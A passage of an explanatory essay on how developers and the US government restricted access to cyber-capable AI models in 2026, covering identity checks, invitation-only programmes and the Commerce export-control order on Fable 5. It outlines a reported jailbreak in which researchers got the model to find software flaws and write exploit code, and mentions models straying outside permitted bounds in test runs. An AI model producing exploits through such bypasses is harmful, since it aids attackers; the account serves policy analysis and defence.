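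An attacker who steals an approved account avoids the identity check. OpenAI therefore tightened its sign-in rules, first for individuals using its most permissive models and then for every individual member. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported that members had until 1 September to add a hardware key or return to default access, a deadline OpenAI later moved to 1 October. The key is a small device containing a secret that cannot be copied to another machine, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Organisations follow separate rules, and for GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must by default come from network addresses the customer has registered.

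The key requirement can exclude people who are under no suspicion. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a member since April wrote that their work account could not use the required security settings. OpenAI support suggested a personal account. The member opened one and passed the document check, but was then told that their identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible.

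### How many honest people a check rejects

Even an accurate check can reject far more honest people than malicious ones if nearly all applicants are honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 100 are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones would turn away 90 malicious people and 4,995 honest people.

| Invented example | Malicious | Honest |
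|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 |
| Rejected | 90 | 4,995 |
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 |

The check rejects 4,995 honest people and 90 malicious ones, or about 55 honest people for each malicious one. Fewer than 2% of the people it rejects are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence against an applicant. The check still reduces the risk, because the share of malicious people falls from one in 1,000 among applicants to about one in 9,500 among those admitted.

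Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the ten could do and how much useful work the 4,995 would have done. If one admitted attacker could shut down a power grid, a developer might accept thousands of wrongful rejections. If the attacker could get similar help from another model, the same rejections would prevent much less harm. Monitoring also matters because it gives the developer a second chance to catch the ten.

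Appeals could correct many of these mistakes, but they could also let in more attackers. Suppose every rejected applicant appeals, and a human reviewer reinstates 80% of the honest ones and is fooled by 10% of the malicious ones. Appeals would then restore access to 3,996 honest people and let in nine more attackers, almost doubling the number of attackers admitted. A developer that worries mainly about attackers therefore has a reason to refuse appeals, while the applicants it wrongly rejects bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

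Nobody can do this calculation for the real programme from OpenAI's announcements and help pages, because they omit the number of applicants, the share of honest people rejected and the share of malicious people admitted. OpenAI says only, in *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI publishes error rates for its models. International Business Times reported that GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted bounds in 0.07% of graded test runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These rates measure how often the models stray from their instructions, not how often people get access by lying on an application. The rate of wrongful acceptances would be hard to measure because a successful impostor may never be caught. OpenAI could more easily estimate wrongful rejections by having people re-examine a random sample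 of refused applications.

### Reasons and appeals

OpenAI decides who gets access, including when a customer uses Daybreak through Amazon's cloud. In April it promised to use "clear, objective criteria" and to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may use its tools for legitimate work. It publishes the factors it considers, but not how much each counts or what standard an applicant must meet. It also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its guidance for refused applicants doesn't list the excluded regions. The Tirana firm therefore cannot assume it is eligible just because OpenAI supports its API in Albania.

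Applicants learn little about why they were refused. OpenAI says its support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a result or override the decision. Members who lose access because of their security settings or plan do receive a notice and can see which requirement they no longer meet.

A detailed explanation of a rejection could teach a malicious applicant how to pass next time, which is a good reason for some secrecy. But it doesn't justify hiding from applicants that their document has expired or their region is unsupported. OpenAI lists common reasons for failing its general identity check on organisations that use the API, including blurry documents and details that do not match. It could give applicants for security access the same kind of help without revealing how it assesses their intentions.

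OpenAI has slightly relaxed its rules on second attempts at verification. In August it allowed neither retries nor appeals. By late November, applicants could retry if the verification screen offered another attempt. A retry repeats the check but does not let applicants answer an objection or ask a different person to review the evidence.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reported passing the document check by Persona, an outside identity-checking service, but still receiving a message from OpenAI that the identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. A teammate passed after several tries on different devices. The researcher suspected a bug caused by accidentally applying as an organisation first, and support staff replied that they could not explain the result.

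The same researcher had already joined Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, and said Anthropic had approved the application instantly. The program loosens cyber safeguards for security professionals who apply. It is separate from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to more capable models. The two companies can therefore reach opposite results about the same person, though the OpenAI application was for personal research. One person's experience is not enough to determine which company's check is more accurate, since a fast approval could mean either an efficient check or a lax one.

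In August, OpenAI said that a technical issue in its verification process had led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again, but did not guarantee approval. One affected user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had held Blue access for more than a month before losing it. They reapplied, and the system found them ineligible. Support staff confirmed that the technical issue had caused the original loss, but said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

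## Invitation-only release by the developer

In an invitation-only release, the developer chooses the users, and outsiders may have no way to apply. A trusted-access programme at least lets anyone in a supported region submit an application. An organisation that the developer doesn't invite receives no refusal, so it gets no reasons and has no decision to appeal. The developer also knows its existing customers and suppliers better than other organisations, so it can easily end up favouring them.

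### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and released it to selected organisations through a programme of the same name. A draft announcement had already leaked because of a mistake in the company's publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of coming models that could exploit software flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

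Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason, and had not built the model specifically for security work. In a few weeks the company used it to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

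Outsiders could check only some of Anthropic's claims. The company described several flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. CyberScoop reported that security experts in the United States and the United Kingdom considered the model a meaningful improvement on earlier ones but disagreed about how much it would matter in practice.

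Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Only maintainers of open-source software could apply for access to the model, through a separate programme.

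Three of the 11 partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, already sold Anthropic's models through their cloud businesses. Almost any list of the companies whose software matters most would include all three, so the overlap doesn't prove favouritism. The choice of security companies is harder to judge, because early use of the model could give CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over competitors that Anthropic had not invited.

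Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, or about $2 million each if split equally among 50 organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups: $2.5 million to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

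Partners agreed to exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", but the announcement set no minimum for what they had to share with organisations outside the programme. Anthropic said it would report publicly within 90 days on the lessons learned and on any repairs it could disclose.

### From 50 organisations to an application form

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The new group included more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

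Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also gave a clearer selection criterion than the April announcement: a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Counting the people at risk is a sensible way to ration a small number of places, but it favours global suppliers and large countries. Albania has fewer than three million people, so an attack that closed all its hospitals would affect far fewer than 100 million people.

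Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, so outsiders couldn't tell how consistently it applied the criterion. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* did list some reported participants, including Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the identity-management company Okta.

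In the June announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

Existing customers still had an easier route to the less restricted Mythos models. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reported that a later version, Mythos 5.1, had no self-service sign-up. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model was for approved Glasswing customers, and other organisations were to ask their account team at Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud. A large customer usually has a named contact on such a team, while a small firm may not know who to ask. The guide also mentioned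 separate vetting for cyber defenders.

On 6 October Anthropic largely replaced invitations with applications. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models, to include Mythos models. It also moved Glasswing's members into the highest of three new tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
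|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attacks | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

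The hypothetical firm in Tirana had no way to apply for Mythos Preview in April, but by October it could have applied for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. The Tirana firm works for hospitals, so it would need a second approval to serve clients, and it could give them only finished work that its staff had reviewed.

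These rules are much closer to a formal gate than the April list was. Applicants can see what evidence they need, receive a decision by email, and reapply after seven days. Those who qualify only for a lower tier get that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of their application. Anthropic still decides what counts as enough evidence and can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

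### OpenAI's Daybreak

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI objected to hand-picked lists, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed verifying users by more automatic and objective methods. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses the most sensitive abilities.

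OpenAI nevertheless chose its own launch partners for Daybreak, which it announced on 11 May. They included Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Daybreak works out how an attacker might get into a piece of software, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment, then proposes and checks repairs. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI tightly controlled access at launch and told other organisations to request a scan or speak to its sales staff.

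Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Anthropic's list and the one in IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Their competitors Fortinet and Zscaler appeared only on OpenAI's list, though they may have been among the organisations that Anthropic did not name. Because the two developers choose separately, one may invite a company that the other overlooked, and both are likely to invite the best-known companies.

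In June OpenAI expanded the programme in *Daybreak*, saying it aimed to help "democratize patching vulnerable software". More than 30 open-source projects, including the Python and Go programming languages, joined Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits to fix the flaws that are discovered. ITPro reported a new partner programme that let security companies build GPT-5.5, with its looser safeguards for verified users, into their products. As with Glasswing, sharing results was voluntary. When OpenAI first gave participants GPT-5.4-Cyber, it said it wanted them to "share what they discover".

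Companies that want to sell services based on OpenAI's security models submit an interest form. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* says that OpenAI reviews the form and contacts the applicant if its work is "a good fit". The published steps don't include a reply to other applicants, and a company that hears nothing is in much the same position as one that was never invited.

OpenAI can argue that its partner list matters less than Anthropic's did in April. A hospital or bank that was not a Daybreak partner could still apply for trusted access and use a less restricted model on its own systems, whereas in April one outside Anthropic's Glasswing had no way to obtain Mythos Preview.

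### The case for a head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving defenders a "head start". The argument is that a model that can find flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. If both sides receive the model on the same day, attackers can start using flaws before defenders have finished repairing them.

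The head start lasts until someone else builds or releases a comparable model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The gap may have been shorter. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That result suggests that defenders could not count on a full year, though it doesn't establish that Kimi K3 was equally good at finding flaws.

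This kind of head start protects many people who never receive the model. When a partner repairs the Linux kernel, every organisation that installs the update benefits, including hospitals in Albania, but repairs to a bank's private software protect only the bank and its customers. Anthropic allowed partners to scan both their own code and open-source code, so the wider public benefit depends on how much of the work went into open-source code.

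### Choosing who gets protection first

Critics objected that a private company was deciding which organisations could protect themselves first while also selling to them. *Who Decides Which Organizations Get Access to Frontier Cybersecurity AI?*, an April commentary from the technology firm Tech Jack Solutions, compared the roughly 40 organisations then reported to be in Glasswing with the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, each of which has hundreds of major operators. Anthropic had not published its selection criteria, so regional hospitals, mid-sized banks and state agencies, which also face serious attacks, could not see why it had chosen others.

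The commercial terms lend this objection some support. Participants could spend the $100 million in credits only on Anthropic's model, and those who came to rely on it would later pay for it. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer organisations that could become large customers. OpenAI has a similar interest. A commentator quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* (2026) called Daybreak the company's "bid to own the security developer toolchain".

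Anthropic's June criterion addresses part of the complaint, since it is reasonable to give early protection to an organisation whose failure would harm 100 million people, whether or not it is a good customer. The company also included nonprofits and gave money to open-source groups that were unlikely to bring in much revenue. But it published the criterion about two months after choosing its first partners, and without a full list of members, outsiders could not compare the organisations it admitted with those it left out.

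Anthropic also had a practical reason to start small. It said that the model could find flaws so quickly that the main difficulty had become verifying, disclosing and repairing them. If 1,000 organisations scan the same open-source program, its few volunteer maintainers may receive many overlapping reports. This explains why Anthropic might limit the number of organisations scanning shared code, but not why a hospital should be unable to scan software that it owns and can repair itself.

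Anthropic acknowledged that the arrangement could not last. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. In April, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such projects. Instead, the US government took a larger role in choosing partners. In July, The Next Web, citing CNBC, reported that both companies' partner lists would need government approval, although the White House described participation as voluntary.

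### The pause in general release

By November 2026 Anthropic was holding back models again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for frontier developers and described steps Anthropic had already taken. One was a pause in the general release of new frontier models, which had delayed some launches. The company wanted to improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

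Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The separate release pause covers models that Anthropic has already built or is close to finishing, and it lasts until the company decides its filters are good enough.

Existing customers keep their current access for now. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, remain in use alongside Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The public can use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 with adjusted safeguards is open to people who have passed the Cyber Verification Program's checks.

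Access to unreleased models is much narrower. Anthropic limited even its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring. It has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic can still offer a new model to a chosen group first, as it did with Mythos Preview. When it expanded the Cyber Verification Program in October, it said the program's tiers would include new models as they appeared.

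The pause has a commercial cost. Anthropic went public on 19 November and reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day, but this had since fallen to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A newly listed company has little to gain financially from announcing product delays, which makes a safety motive more credible. However, customers waiting for a new model have no published test for predicting when the pause will end.

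Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, drawing on reporting by Axios, described a proposal for a more lasting form of restricted release, which would offer advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing their full abilities to the public. It also reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Models withheld from the public can still misbehave when the few people with access use them. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

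## Export-control orders against a released model

Anthropic could end its November 2026 release pause whenever it was satisfied with its filters, but it could not choose when to end the restrictions that the US Commerce Department imposed in June on two models already in use. The department relied on export-control law, which Congress designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, although users of Fable 5 received only the model's answers and never the model itself.

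### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main power over exports of civilian products that could also serve a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company may need a licence from BIS to export a controlled item. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications.

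BIS can control an item by adding it to a public list, where each entry has a classification number and a description that companies can check their products against. It can also require a licence for a particular use or customer, as section 744.22 of the regulations does for military intelligence services in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela.

An is-informed letter is a private letter in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The requirement starts at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Many were forerunners of broader, public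 restrictions. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the other departments do not have to approve the letters (S&P Global, 2026).

A company can also export technology without sending it abroad. If a laboratory in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer it employs, the law treats this as an export to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule on these "deemed exports", which covers any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule does not cover a release to a French engineer with a green card. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to it.

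### A published rule for model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control frontier models through a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025. It created a new export-control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains how the rule worked.

The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold BIS chose as a reasonable stand-in for a model's abilities and expected to raise over time. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. For any other model above the threshold, the developer needed a licence to send the weights to anyone in the world, unless an exception applied.

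The exceptions and the chances of getting a licence depended on where the recipient was located and headquartered. The United States and 18 allies formed the first tier, for which BIS would presume approval. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places formed the third, for which it would presume denial. Most countries were in the second tier. BIS would normally refuse licences for them too, but an American developer could store weights in a data centre in Albania, for example, without a licence if the building met published security standards.

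The control on weights would not have affected the firm in Tirana, because it uses a hosted model. Hosted access was also the rule's main gap. A foreign intelligence service could have used the same model through the same kind of account, and BIS would have had to rely on the developer to notice.

Companies never had to apply for a licence under the new entry. On 13 May 2025, two days before the requirement was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Under either description, Commerce had abandoned the only list entry written for frontier models, and it used a letter when it wanted to restrict one 13 months later.

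### Amazon's report and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Within three days, researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and reseller, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used certain prompts to get the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it.

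The report reached the White House, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Digital Today, officials had the National Security Agency review the findings and judged the evidence sufficient. About six senior officials then joined three calls with Anthropic. The officials included Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

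Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of how much warning Anthropic received on Friday 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. If the Anthropic source is right, the deadline passed almost three hours before the company received anything in writing.

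Lutnick signed the letter to Amodei, which arrived at 5:21 pm. Its central sentence required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person "wherever located", so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

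Anthropic described the order as a directive to suspend foreign access. Technically, Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement, and he explained how to apply. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that applications had to go through BIS's ordinary online portal and mention the letter. But Anthropic had to cut off every foreign user until BIS granted a licence. Only Anthropic, as the exporter, could follow these instructions. A customer such as the firm in Tirana had not received the letter and could not have applied for itself.

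The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. It received a normal reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had taken about four and a half hours to comply with the order.

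### Annex A and the end of the controls

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on Sunday 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the evidence and legal basis for the order and the criteria for lifting it. They asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

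On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic would no longer need a licence to give the model to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies.

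The licence requirement still applied to everyone else, and Lutnick could change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Organisations in Annex A therefore had no assurance of keeping access to Mythos 5. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected organisations but could not offer foreigners Fable 5, the version built for the public. The different treatment made some sense because officials could examine a list of about 100 organisations but not Fable 5's millions of users.

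Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a third letter on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

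Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The second condition matters more, because Anthropic can try to keep its commitments but cannot control what Lutnick considers a change of circumstances.

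Anthropic's announcement went beyond the three commitments. The company offered designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It also said it would share threat reports with the government before publishing them and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, so not all of it was a concession to end the order. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick remain private.

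### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's defence rested on a distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said no tester had found one for Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the reported technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day.

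A filter can fail in this way without exposing anything very dangerous. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got only requests within this margin past the filter.

Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If the results are right, an attacker could have got almost everything in Amazon's examples from another model during the shutdown.

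The comparison's results do not show how far the technique could have gone on harder targets. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a bypass that produces an ordinary result on one program might produce an extraordinary one on another. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, while it was trying to get its product back on sale. It first mentioned only "minor vulnerabilities", then added on 30 June that the model had written exploit code in one case. Officials therefore had more reason for concern than the first statement suggested, though this does not make the technique dangerous.

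David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in much stronger terms, describing the jailbreak as making a "cyber weapon" operable and accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Kessler later testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have reached that view after 12 June, so that view does not prove that officials ignored their own experts.

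The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort and that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. But Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information without committing to withdraw the model. Officials who believed they had proof of a threat could easily have heard this as a refusal, though it was a reasonable reply if nobody had shown Amodei written evidence.

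Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. If the company had known on 12 June exactly what officials wanted fixed, it might have offered the filter without a global shutdown. But the work took up to two weeks, and officials who feared an attack would not have wanted Fable 5 online in the meantime.

Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. The Amazon report gives the order a plausible security motive, but it does not explain why Commerce acted against only one developer if eight models could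 do the same.

### What the government has not disclosed

Bloomberg obtained and published the first letter, on which Commerce declined to comment. In it, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. He did not say which service, what it might do with them, or how the jailbreak made this more likely.

Officials gave no fuller account when they relaxed the order. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy them. The new filter is part of the explanation, but it protected Fable 5, and Lutnick released Mythos 5 first. Concern about China may also have contributed. Semafor reported that the government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean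 telecommunications company. Limiting access to a government-approved list of American organisations would address that concern in a way that a better filter would not.

On 3 August five senators asked six senior officials for the standards, legal authorities and appeal process behind restrictions on AI models. They also asked how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The industry had no agreed test for this either, but Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

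People could still dispute such a score, because officials would have to decide how much weight to give each measure. Amazon's technique, for example, would score low on the first measure, since by Anthropic's account it added nothing to what other models offered. But it would score higher on the third, because it amounts to asking a model to read some code and fix it, which sounds easy to do.

### Is using a model an export?

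One of the two legal powers Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act as codified, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The four House members asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the same section requires before it identifies a technology for control.

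The other power, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in one of the listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But a hospital in Canada needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian spy agency, and the firm found no precedent for using that risk to control access by every foreigner.

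Both powers also require an export, and lawyers disagreed about what Anthropic had exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three possibilities, of which the model's weights best fit the definition of technology. But the weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them alone would not reach ordinary users. It would reach foreign staff who work with the weights, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

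Alternatively, a model's answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. Users clearly receive the model's answers, but most of them, such as a recipe or a meeting summary, would not qualify. Lutnick's letter, however, named the two models and did not identify any dangerous category of answer.

The broadest reading, and the one Anthropic had to follow, covers access itself. BIS has published three advisory opinions since 2009, from which companies concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power to control remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators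 sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Commerce could answer that access may gradually give away the technology through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. If that slow and imperfect method of copying does not make sharing a program a release of technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

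The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exemption for software already in wide circulation. This is hard to reconcile with its main argument, because if customers of a hosted model never receive any software, Anthropic has not put any into circulation.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, when he had to infer it from Anthropic's description. The lawyers who wrote after Bloomberg published the letter were more doubtful, particularly about users inside the United States. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and also raised constitutional objections. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

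### A legal power without a published standard

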